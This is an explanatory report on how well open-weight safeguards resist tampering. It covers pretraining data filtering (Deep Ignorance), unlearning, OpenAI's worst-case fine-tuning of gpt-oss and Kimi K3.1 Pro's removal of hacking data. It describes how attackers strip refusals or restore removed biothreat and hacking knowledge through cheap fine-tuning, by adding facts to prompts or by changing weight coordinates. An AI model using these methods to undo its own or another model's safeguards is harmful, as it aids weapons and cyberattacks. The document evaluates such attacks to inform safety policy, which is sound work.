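Both filtered models fell to roughly the guessing level when the options were hidden, but when the options were shown, filtering removed only about half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the rest came from general tricks the models had picked up for multiple-choice tests. That is plausible, but it means the case that the models lack the dangerous knowledge depends mostly on the version with the options hidden.

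Filtering hardly reduced the models' general ability, although it removed a good deal of harmless text. A companion post, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, calls this surprising and concludes that developers should worry more about removing too little than too much. The models were weak, however. The team stopped training once the unfiltered one reached 50 percent on the ordinary WMDP biology test, where Zephyr-7B scored about 64 before unlearning. Filtering may be harder when a model is good enough to work out missing facts from related ones.

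### Ten thousand steps of retraining

For the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers of the kind used to write WMDP's questions. Two passes through the papers took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran the attack four times, twice adjusting all the weights and twice adjusting only a small set of added ones. All the models improved on the biothreat test, but according to EleutherAI the filtered ones still did noticeably worse than the unfiltered one. For comparison, the team also treated the unfiltered model with Circuit-Breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles a finished model's internal signals on dangerous topics. That model's score shot back up after a small amount of tampering.

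The team also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles, as a stand-in for customers who adapt a model without bad intent. The filtered models learned nothing about biothreats from this, while Circuit-Breaking again failed quickly. This is an advantage over RMU, which ten harmless texts were enough to undo. Another method beat filtering in only one kind of attack. When the attacker adjusted the model's internal signals directly, the filtered models did surprisingly well on the version of the test that showed the answer options, but not on the other version.

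In the version published at ICLR in 2026, O'Brien and colleagues ask whether 10,000 steps is enough and concede that in absolute terms it "is not a very large amount". Anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more for little extra money. All four attacks together took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a single run costs around $50 and conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. EleutherAI reports that the filtered models still trailed after the run priced at $50, so a full reversal might cost somewhat more, but it would still be cheap. The attack used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training.

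O'Brien and colleagues hope instead that attackers will lack the data they need. Based on the cost of WMDP and its collections of papers, they estimate that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble something similar. Truly dangerous material could be even harder to collect. But the papers used in the attack came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, so most of an attacker's spending would go toward choosing the right ones. EleutherAI claims only that filtering resists tampering, and does not expect it to withstand an arbitrary amount of good data. It hopes this resistance is enough against "data-scarce actors".

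Filtering training data well also leaves the developer with a collection of the documents an attacker would want, which is why O'Brien and colleagues did not publish theirs. A government that learns a company has filtered its data should ask what the company did with the documents it removed.

### Looking the answer up

O'Brien and colleagues also measured how well the filtered models could use missing facts supplied in the prompt. They took 1,000 abstracts from the biothreat papers and had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each one. Each question had to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had the abstract. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored close to chance. With the right abstract in the prompt, they scored close to the unfiltered model.

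Circuit-Breaking helped here because it disrupts a model's handling of the topic wherever the information comes from. A filtered model with Circuit-Breaking added resisted answering even when given the abstract. But fine-tuning removes Circuit-Breaking, and every defence the team tried failed when they combined fine-tuning with the abstracts.

A non-expert could answer these questions from the abstract, so the test did not measure more worrying kinds of help, such as reconciling fifty papers or explaining to an amateur why an experiment failed. Still, the unfiltered model's advantage mostly disappeared once the facts were in the prompt, and filtering doesn't stop a user from putting them there. Filtering therefore does not meet the condition of no outside supply, however well it is done. When the missing information is easy to find by searching, a removal claim based on filtering applies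 mainly to people who can't search or don't know what to look for.

### Why ignorance does not guarantee slow learning

The attacks on Deep Ignorance show only how the models fared against what the team tried. A government would prefer a certificate, which would use some property of the released model to guarantee that no attack of a stated kind can restore the capability in fewer than a certain number of updates. The obvious property to use is the information left in the model, which has to be zero under Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal. A model with no trace of the material would seem to have to learn it from scratch, which would take many updates.

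Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, proved that this doesn't follow. A very small model is enough to see why. It has a single weight w, and for an input x it predicts

y = w·x

The task to be recovered has two examples, x = 1 with the right answer 1 and x = −1 with the right answer −1. The developer releases the model with w = 0, so it predicts 0 for every input. Its outputs contain no information about the right answers, so no method of reading those outputs could do better than guessing.

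An attacker now fine-tunes it. The error to be reduced is half the squared difference between prediction and answer, averaged over the two examples:

L(w) = ½(w − 1)²

The slope of L at any point is w − 1, which at w = 0 is −1. Gradient descent subtracts the slope times the step size, so with a step of size 1

new w = 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1

The model now predicts 1 for 1 and −1 for −1. It went from complete ignorance to a perfect score in one update.

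Let I be the information left in a model at release, and τ the number of updates the fastest permitted attack needs. A certificate based on information alone is a rule B such that B(I) ≤ τ for every model it covers. The little model has I = 0 and τ = 1, so B(0) can be at most 1. If we know only that the information is gone, we can guarantee only that recovery takes at least one update.

Zero information about the answers does not imply fast recovery either. Rosati and colleagues compare two versions of a model with two weights, y = a·b·x. If the developer releases it with a = 0 and b = 1, one step of gradient descent restores perfect prediction. If both weights are 0, the gradient is zero, so ordinary gradient descent never changes them. At release, the two versions behave identically and neither holds any information about the answers.

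The difference is how much the model still has to learn. In the one-weight example, the input was the answer, and the model only had to learn to pass it on. A language model trained on ordinary biology and chemistry has likewise already learned much of what it needs to understand whatever the filter removed, just as someone with a degree in virology will quickly learn about a virus they have never heard of.

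A certificate could exclude toy models on the grounds that no real body of knowledge comes back in one step. That exclusion would require a reason why large language models are different, and the reason has to be about how they learn under attack. Rosati and colleagues say much the same, presenting their theorem as a limit on certificates that use information alone and accepting that filtering and unlearning may slow an attacker down.

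### The test on the actual models

Rosati and colleagues then tested the strong-filter and unfiltered Deep Ignorance models. Different sets of weights can describe exactly the same model, so before the attack the team converted the weights to an equivalent set. This required no data or training and left the model's outputs unchanged, but it altered how much a fine-tuning update of a given size changed the model.

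They fine-tuned on WMDP biology questions for 293 updates and held back 100 questions for testing. They ran each condition three times, with the questions in a different order each time. The table gives average final accuracy in percent. The last column gives the median number of updates before accuracy on the training questions first reached 60 percent.

| Model | Questions used in training | Unseen questions | Updates to 60% |
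|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, after a change that speeds learning | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, after a change that slows learning | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |

The filtered model's ten-point disadvantage vanished on the training questions. The last row is an equal problem for Deep Ignorance, because an unfiltered model, with all its knowledge, looks more resistant than the filtered one. A developer could therefore get a good result on a short fine-tuning test without removing anything. Rosati and colleagues conclude in their introduction that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" after accounting for the choice of coordinates.

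Their numbers don't support a conclusion that strong. Accuracy on questions the model has just trained on partly measures memorization. On unseen questions, the change of coordinates narrowed the filtered model's gap from 14.7 points to 6.0. With only 100 unseen questions, chance can easily move a score by five points, so the true remaining gap could be zero or twice as large.

The comparison is also lopsided. Rosati and colleagues sped up the filtered model and slowed down the unfiltered one, but did not report speeding up the unfiltered one. By their own argument, a fair comparison would use each model's fastest form, and the unfiltered model might then have pulled ahead again.

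The choice of test matters too. Rosati and colleagues trained on exam questions, including those that O'Brien and colleagues had dropped as guessable. A model can improve on such questions by learning what right answers tend to look like. After this training, the unmodified filtered model scored 45.3 percent on unseen questions, about the same as always picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues had trained on scientific papers, which teach the subject but not the patterns in the exam's answers.

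The new attack was also much shorter. It showed the model 1,172 questions, while the original ran for about 10,000 steps with 16 long passages in each. Rosati and colleagues did not repeat the long attack with the coordinates changed, so it is unknown whether the filtered models' advantage would have survived it. They tested one model size on one benchmark, and they limit their conclusion to "these runs and budget".

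The experiment undermines the way people have used the Deep Ignorance result more than the result itself. The phrase "resists 10,000 steps" describes how the model held up against one set of attacks, rather than a fixed property of the model, and a preparation that takes a single pass over part of the weights may change the number. O'Brien and colleagues had already written in 2025 that tests like theirs give only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave. EleutherAI had invited others to stress-test the models, but the team had apparently not published a reply to Rosati and colleagues by early December 2026.

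### Other models and other measures

No published experiment has repeated Deep Ignorance at a larger scale. Several teams have run similar experiments on smaller models. They agree that filtering reduces knowledge more in larger models, but they agree much less on how long an attacker needs to restore that knowledge.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They compared removing whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, with removing only the medical words and phrases inside documents. At the largest size, a model trained without the medical words and phrases was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For whole-document filtering, the figure was about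 one thirtieth.

Those are large effects on what the models knew at release, but the effects on recovery were much smaller. On Rathi and Radford's measure, at 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed only about 1.5 times as much text to undo document filtering, the kind used in Deep Ignorance, as to undo RMU, the unlearning method that five texts defeated. Undoing the finer method took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU. O'Brien and colleagues had reported that filtering had an advantage of more than ten times over methods applied after training.

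Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, November 2026) found even less resistance. They also filtered out medical documents and measured how much medical text an attacker needed to bring a filtered model level with an unfiltered one. For a model of about one billion parameters, 100,000 tokens was enough, roughly the length of a novel, whereas 305 million tokens had not been enough in Deep Ignorance.

The two studies measured different things, which probably explains most of that contrast. Glarou and Jaggi, like Rathi and Radford, measured how well a model predicts the next word of a medical article. A model can improve at that as soon as it picks up the vocabulary and style of such articles, well before it knows enough medical facts to answer exam questions. A developer who quotes either number should therefore say what the attacker was trying to recover.

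Glarou and Jaggi mainly tested an addition to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. At one billion parameters, this raised the amount of training text an attacker needed from 100,000 tokens to 2.1 million, about 20 times as much, with little harm to general ability. The advantage over plain filtering was only threefold in their smallest model, so it may grow with size. But 2.1 million tokens is still very little text, and a related method tested by O'Brien and colleagues didn't clearly help. They mixed documents containing false biology into the training data and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. The fake documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

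Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, studied protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting what a mutation will do. Developers usually publish the weights, and their preferred safeguard is to leave viral proteins out of the training data. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without these proteins. Filtering made the models worse on viruses while leaving other abilities almost unchanged, and the effect grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost ability. This cost the most for the largest model, at $47 to $79.

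In that study, filtering did very uneven damage. The largest model got much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in the family of viruses that includes HIV, but hardly changed on the family that includes influenza, so a good average can hide a category where filtering achieved almost nothing. Permitted data also restored some of the lost ability. When the team fine-tuned the filtered model only on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, the model closed 63 percent of its original gap on viral mutations, or 33 percent on a second set of tests. An unfiltered model with the same extra training remained ahead. Even so, this result makes the Wikipedia test in Deep Ignorance look rather easy, since a hospital or drug company would adapt a model on material much closer to the removed subject.

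Recovery took more resources in larger protein models, and Maiwald and colleagues think this could become a substantial obstacle for much larger ones. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, however, undoing plain filtering took slightly less text as the models grew. These trends are too inconsistent to extrapolate to leading open-weight models, which are far bigger than any of these.

### What filtering is worth as evidence

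A government should still give more weight to a claim of filtering than to a claim of unlearning. Unlearning starts with a model that has the knowledge, and outside tests repeatedly found that the knowledge remained afterward. A developer who filters the training data has at least a sound reason to expect that the removed documents left no trace in the model. The best test available supports that expectation over thousands of steps of further training, and filtered models don't regain the knowledge by accident when trained on unrelated text. The size of the advantage is disputed, and there are no estimates for models of the sizes relevant to release decisions. Casper and colleagues write in a survey that curating training data is increasingly understood to be a key intervention, but the survey's first two authors also led Deep Ignorance.

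A developer that claims to have filtered its data also has to give details. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several large developers mentioned filtering for safety, but none said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the effect. "We filtered the data" could describe using a list of 6,000 terms with a measured error rate, or a quick search for a few keywords. A developer can report the share of documents removed and how many known dangerous ones the filter missed. It can also train two small models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, to show that the filter made a difference.

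How well filtering works also depends on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise scientific knowledge because a model learns such knowledge from a small set of documents. They found that it does not reliably work for tendencies such as writing abusive text or going along with harmful requests, which require no special knowledge. Hacking probably lies somewhere in between, since much of it consists of ordinary programming skill that developers want to keep, so evidence from biology should not count as support for a claim about cyberattacks.

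Neither method yields a certificate, which would require proving a limit on how fast any permitted attack can progress, whatever coordinates the attacker chooses. Rosati and colleagues leave open how to do that for real models. Until someone does, a developer can only report which attacks failed and on what budget, and a better attack can make that report outdated within a week.

The computing needed to attack a filtered model costs under $100, so the main obstacles for an attacker are mostly getting the data and having the skill to use it. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to dangerous data as well as to models. Their results give this some support, because their models needed examples from a family of viruses to become good at it and did not readily generalise from other families. If the missing documents are free to download, a capable attacker has to do little more than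 choose them. If they are secret or not yet written, the same filter could remain effective for much longer. An official weighing a claim about filtered data therefore has to find out how easily an outsider could obtain what the developer left out, which testing the model alone cannot show.

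## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing what an attacker could make of the weights

OpenAI removed some dangerous biology from the training data of gpt-oss, the two open-weight models it published in August 2025, but it justified publishing them mainly with a worst-case fine-tuning test. It trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Then it checked whether the fine-tuned model crossed OpenAI's own danger threshold, and whether that model could do much that existing open models couldn't. This kind of argument can succeed even if the model has kept all its dangerous capabilities, as long as the worst version of it is tolerable.

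According to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman announced in March the company's first open-weight models since GPT-2, but in July the company postponed them indefinitely because of security concerns.

### The attacker OpenAI imagined

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attacker with technical skill, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect dangerous data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can train a finished one much further. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training of the larger model took 2.1 million H100 chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $4 million, so the attacker could perhaps afford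 the original run and mainly lacks the know-how to build such a model.

The team used OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests in order to remove its refusals. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a web browser on a mixture of internal and public biology questions. The public material included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions. OpenAI also had o3, one of its closed models, insert errors into laboratory procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them, because it trailed human experts most on this task. The browser makes this test more realistic than most tests of removal, since a real attacker can also look things up.

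For hacking, the team used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden text. The model had a command line with standard security tools and a browser that blocked sites with published solutions.

### What the training achieved

OpenAI calls its threshold for dangerous capability "High". In biology, a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that threshold, so o3 was the main closed model for comparison. For the biology comparison, the team used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse. The table combines results from the paper and the model card.

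| Test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | about 20% | higher | lower |
| Practical laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for a strong individual | between the two | one point higher |
| Errors in published procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | lower | lower |
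| Errors in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | lower | lower |
| Professional hacking challenges | none | no comparison | three points lower |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | none | no comparison | equal, both at 0% |

The released model scored zero on the long answers because it refused to give any, while the retrained version beat the expert baseline. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well on these as o3, and three to five points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

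Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and to the browser. That is worrying because neither requires millions of dollars. People had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, and an attacker who downloads one and connects it to a search tool might get much of the benefit without training a model.

The hacking results barely changed. gpt-oss hadn't refused the hacking tasks in the first place, and it mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early. Other techniques added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. They think someone searching open-source code in private might be able to make that many attempts, but that needing so many would probably deter an attacker trying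 to stay unnoticed on a live system.

### What a test of the released version misses

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much more dangerous models become when someone strips out their safeguards. The study, from the safety organisation FAR.AI, covered models of 0.5 to 405 billion parameters from two families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. It estimated danger by multiplying two rates:

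effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP × share of dangerous requests answered

The safety gap is this product after the safeguards are removed minus the product before. In one version of the attack, the researchers fine-tuned each model on only 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The table shows the biology products, calculated from the study's published rates for Llama.

| Parameters | WMDP accuracy after attack | Requests answered, before → after | Product, before → after | Gap |
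|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% → 58% | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 67% | 3% → 70% | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 82% | 18% → 78% | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens with model size. It roughly doubles from the smallest Llama to the largest, although the 70-billion-parameter model breaks the pattern because it answered 18 percent of the requests even with its safeguards on. The attack left accuracy almost unchanged at every size, so the safeguards suppressed answers without removing knowledge. Someone who tested only the released versions would have rated the 1-billion- and 405-billion-parameter models about equally safe.

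For a release decision, the product after the attack matters more than the gap, because the gap can also widen when larger models refuse more requests before the attack. This happened with Qwen, whose smallest model answered 74 percent of the biological requests before any attack, while its largest answered 21 percent. After the attack, the product rose from 0.23 for the smallest model to 0.77 for the largest.

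The measure is crude, because a model that knew nothing, guessed on WMDP and answered every request would still score 0.25. The fine-tuning also made the models worse at ordinary trivia questions, although the largest models declined less. The researchers only removed refusals and, unlike OpenAI with gpt-oss, didn't teach the models anything new, so their figures show roughly what a low-effort attack achieves.

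### A filter with little visible effect

OpenAI used filters it had built for an earlier model, GPT-4o, to remove material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. It also gave several biology datasets about half their usual weight. The model card lists the filtering as a safety measure.

In the paper, Wallace and colleagues are more sceptical about the effect of reducing the biology data. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology training data OpenAI had not reduced in the same way. They expected o4-mini to do better at biology once both models had been trained to stop refusing, but the two performed about equally. They concluded that reducing the data "did not have a substantial effect".

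This result is compatible with the Deep Ignorance experiments, where the strong filter removed every flagged document. Halving a dataset may leave most of its subject matter in place, and o4-mini may differ from gpt-oss in other ways. Casper and colleagues suggest that how well filtering works may depend heavily on how developers do it.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may have little to gain from training gpt-oss on more biology data. But they didn't try putting back the documents that had been filtered out, which might have made the model more dangerous, and they list this as a limitation of the study. An official who had read only the model card might have counted the filter in favour of release, although OpenAI's comparison gives little reason to do so.

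### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They received an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and test setup, and results from an earlier attack of the same kind on o4-mini. They also had an hour to question the paper's authors. METR (2025) did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model.

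The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked urgent. It added training data on debugging laboratory procedures, updated a virology test and created TroubleshootingBench from procedures that had never been online. These changes improved the test because they came before the final result and made the simulated attacker stronger where the model was weakest.

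OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations. One was to give the model several attempts at every test and keep the best, which OpenAI expected to add little. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the danger threshold because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because dropping it would have left a major gap.

The third was to estimate how much an open model could help someone closed models refuse to help. OpenAI replied that closed models already answer nearly all of the test questions, which are mostly harmless stand-ins, so the estimate would reveal little about real malicious tasks. The reply is fair, but it exposes a weakness in the comparison with o3. The public can't use the version of o3 that never refuses. OpenAI treated it as an upper limit on what someone might get by tricking the ordinary version, and the tests couldn't measure how close real users come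 to that limit.

### How far below the threshold?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High. This is good evidence for 2025, because few attackers could have matched OpenAI's training methods. But the margin was thin. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold in biology, and o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. Much of the case for gpt-oss's safety therefore depended on the model being poor at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

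The expert baselines also don't match the High threshold very well, because the threshold concerns help for novices, while the tests compare the model with PhD scientists. A model that finds fewer errors than a good virologist could still find many more than an amateur would. OpenAI reasonably uses the expert scores as indicators and bases its final decision on wider evidence, but a government would want to see a study of novices working with the model.

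Like the Deep Ignorance attacks, OpenAI's test gives only a lower bound on the danger. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and better set-ups might have drawn more capability from the model. Attackers can also keep applying newer methods to the same weights for years, though by then most would probably choose a newer model.

Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because they can't add controls after release. OpenAI used the same High threshold for gpt-oss as for its closed models.

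### How much did the release add?

For its second argument, about marginal risk, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them scored about as well as gpt-oss or better. The comparison was in one respect unfair to gpt-oss, because OpenAI had retrained it but not the other models, which might also have improved.

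The exception was TroubleshootingBench, where both the original and the retrained gpt-oss did significantly better than all three rivals. The retrained model was also slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. Both tests measure the skill in which gpt-oss was too weak to reach the danger threshold, so the release seems to have added most to the capability that mattered most for safety. Wallace and colleagues accept that it may have contributed a small amount of new biological capability.

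The result also depended on when the comparison was made. OpenAI at first compared the retrained gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the review, and OpenAI found them competitive with the retrained model. The marginal risk of gpt-oss had therefore fallen within weeks, although the model itself was no less dangerous.

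It is unclear whether anyone had tested those rivals in a similar way. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had evaluated their models with the safeguards removed. The blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that Meta and DeepSeek don't visibly ask what malicious fine-tuning could do. A careful developer who relies on marginal risk may therefore be adopting the standards of less careful ones.

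### Small steps and a moving baseline

Suppose the best open model scores 40 on some test of dangerous skill, experts put the danger line at 60, and a government accepts any release that raises the best open score by no more than three points. If each new model adds exactly three, the seventh scores 61, which is over the line even though every developer followed the rule. With a release every two months, this takes 14 months.

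Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. A government could apply that advice by setting a fixed limit on the risk of any release, regardless of what rival models can do. It could also compare new releases only with models available on a certain date, so that each release doesn't raise the risk allowed for the next. Under either rule, blocking a single release can achieve little if an equally capable model is already free to download, but a regulator who accepts that argument every time has no limit on the risk they will allow.

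Comparisons with closed models go out of date even faster. In 2025, scoring below o3 was mildly reassuring because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High level. By September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had a model at its Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Scoring below the best closed model is therefore no longer much evidence that an open model is safe.

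Test results for Kimi K3 show how much room that standard now leaves for stronger open models. The Decoder reported that K3 scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks, against 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. Even if an open model doubled K3's score, its developer could still truthfully say that it trailed the frontier by a wide margin.

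OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a more capable general-purpose open-weight model since gpt-oss. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* describes OpenAI still using gpt-oss-120b to test its own chip in August 2026, and none of the releases OpenAI listed that autumn, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, was an open-weight model. Other developers may have run worst-case tests without publishing them. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace, and that developers would then need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks. Their test gave OpenAI a reason to release a model whose worst-case version stayed below High, but it doesn't provide a way to make a model safe to release once that version reaches High.

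## Kimi K3.1 Pro: hacking data removed before the weights were published

OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss, but found little sign that reducing its biology data had any effect. Moonshot AI, by contrast, published a measurement of how much its filtering had weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro at hacking, but gave no figure for how much of that ability an attacker could restore.

Moonshot announced the model on 23 October 2026 and at first offered it only through its own apps and programming interface. On 4 November it put the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives the size as 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time.

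During development, Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily with more post-training, the training that follows a model's main run. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to two sources. One was security-related text in the data for mid-training, the stage between the broad initial training and the final tuning. The other was security tasks the model practised on in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

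### The exploit test

Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test called xdev-bench-hard. Antipov (2026), in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, gives the fullest account of the test. Each task reproduces a real flaw in widely used software, such as the Linux kernel or the mail server Exim. The model works as an agent. It receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. The model succeeds only if it gets the target to run code the model has chosen, inside an isolated environment, and brings back a hidden string as proof. It has three attempts per task and no strict limit on time or generated text.

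Antipov correctly warns that a score of 81 percent doesn't mean the model could break into eight out of ten programs, since it starts with the code and a hint. But the set-up is fairly realistic for attacks on people who haven't installed the fix for a newly disclosed flaw. Maier reports that the flaws were recently disclosed ones and that the software's usual defences were switched on. An attacker who reads about such a flaw in open-source software also has the code and something like a hint.

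The table gives the scores Moonshot reported for K3.1 Pro, its predecessor and two rival models. Constantin (2026) also reports most of them in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Weights | Tasks solved within three attempts | Number solved, if there were 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | closed | 100% | 21 |
| K3.1 Pro without the filtering | unpublished | 90.5% | 19 |
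| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | open | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | open | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 33.3% | 7 |

Without filtering, the new model would have scored 57.2 points higher than its predecessor (90.5 versus 33.3). Filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points. The model that anyone can now download still scores 47.7 points higher than its predecessor, about 83 percent of the unfiltered gain.

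The last column of the table is an inference. All five percentages match a whole number of tasks out of 21, which would be an odd coincidence if the test had 50 or 100 tasks. The true number could also be a multiple of 21, such as 42. If it was 21, the filtered model solved two fewer tasks. Two equally skilled models could easily differ by that much by luck, so the comparison is weak evidence that the filtering did anything. The rise from seven tasks to 17 is much too large to be explained by luck.

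Allowing three attempts also affects what the scores mean. Suppose that all tasks are equally hard and that each attempt succeeds with the same probability p. The share solved within three attempts is then

1 − (1 − p)³

A score of 90.5 percent implies that p is about 54 percent, and a score of 81.0 percent implies about 42 percent. On these assumptions, the released model would reach 89 percent with four attempts and 94 percent with five. This is only a rough guide, because real tasks vary in difficulty and the model may never solve some of them. It suggests that an attacker working on a private copy of the software could make up for the filtering with one or two more attempts.

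### A skill that comes with programming

Moonshot's explanation, as Antipov reports it, is that a model which gets better at programming, finding bugs and carrying out long sequences of actions will also get better at security tasks, even if nobody trains it to hack.

This is plausible, because exploiting a flaw and repairing one require mostly the same work. A programmer debugging unfamiliar code reads it, guesses where it goes wrong, runs it, studies the result and tries again. Someone writing an exploit does all of that and then has to work out how to take advantage of the flaw. That last step takes some specialised knowledge, which a filter can target, but the other steps use the skills that customers pay a coding model for. Moonshot AI reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind the closed model Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent.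 A developer that wanted to reduce hacking ability to a low level would probably have to give up much of that performance.

Deep Ignorance studied biology, which is an easier case than hacking because the documents to remove were a small set. Nobody has identified a similarly small set of hacking documents that a developer could remove without making the model worse at programming.

Still, Moonshot's scores don't prove its explanation. The filter may have missed a lot of security material, which would produce much the same scores. Figures for how much Moonshot removed, and how much known security material got through, would help distinguish the two explanations.

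Another complication is that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, as 问舟 (2026) also reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. K3 could already solve a third of the tasks, and leaving security data out of the later stages can't remove what it had already learned. In Deep Ignorance, by contrast, the filtered models were trained from scratch. The K3.1 Pro experiment shows what happens when a developer leaves security data out of only the later stages of training, and a model never trained on such material might do considerably worse.

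The 9.5-point drop may also overstate how much the filtering reduced skill. The test uses disclosed flaws, and some of the deleted text may have described those same flaws. If so, part of the drop would come from lost recall of particular answers.

### Moonshot's case for publishing

Moonshot did not claim to have removed all of the model's hacking ability. According to Antipov, it didn't intend to, because it wants organisations to be able to check their own code with the model. If the filtering had brought the score down to 10 percent, those organisations would have lost the tool too.

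Moonshot also argues, in Maier's account, that such capabilities should spread gradually, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This argument has merit because closed models reach defenders first, under some supervision. Software companies have therefore had at least three months to find and repair flaws with a stronger tool before the open model is released. The delay helps with flaws that can be found and fixed in that time.

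It does less for flaws that already have a fix, which are the ones in Moonshot's test. These stay dangerous wherever a system's owner is slow to install updates. Three months is also a permissive standard. The UK AI Security Institute estimated this summer that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them, according to Import AI (2026). Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A developer could therefore narrow the gap further and still comply with a three-month rule.

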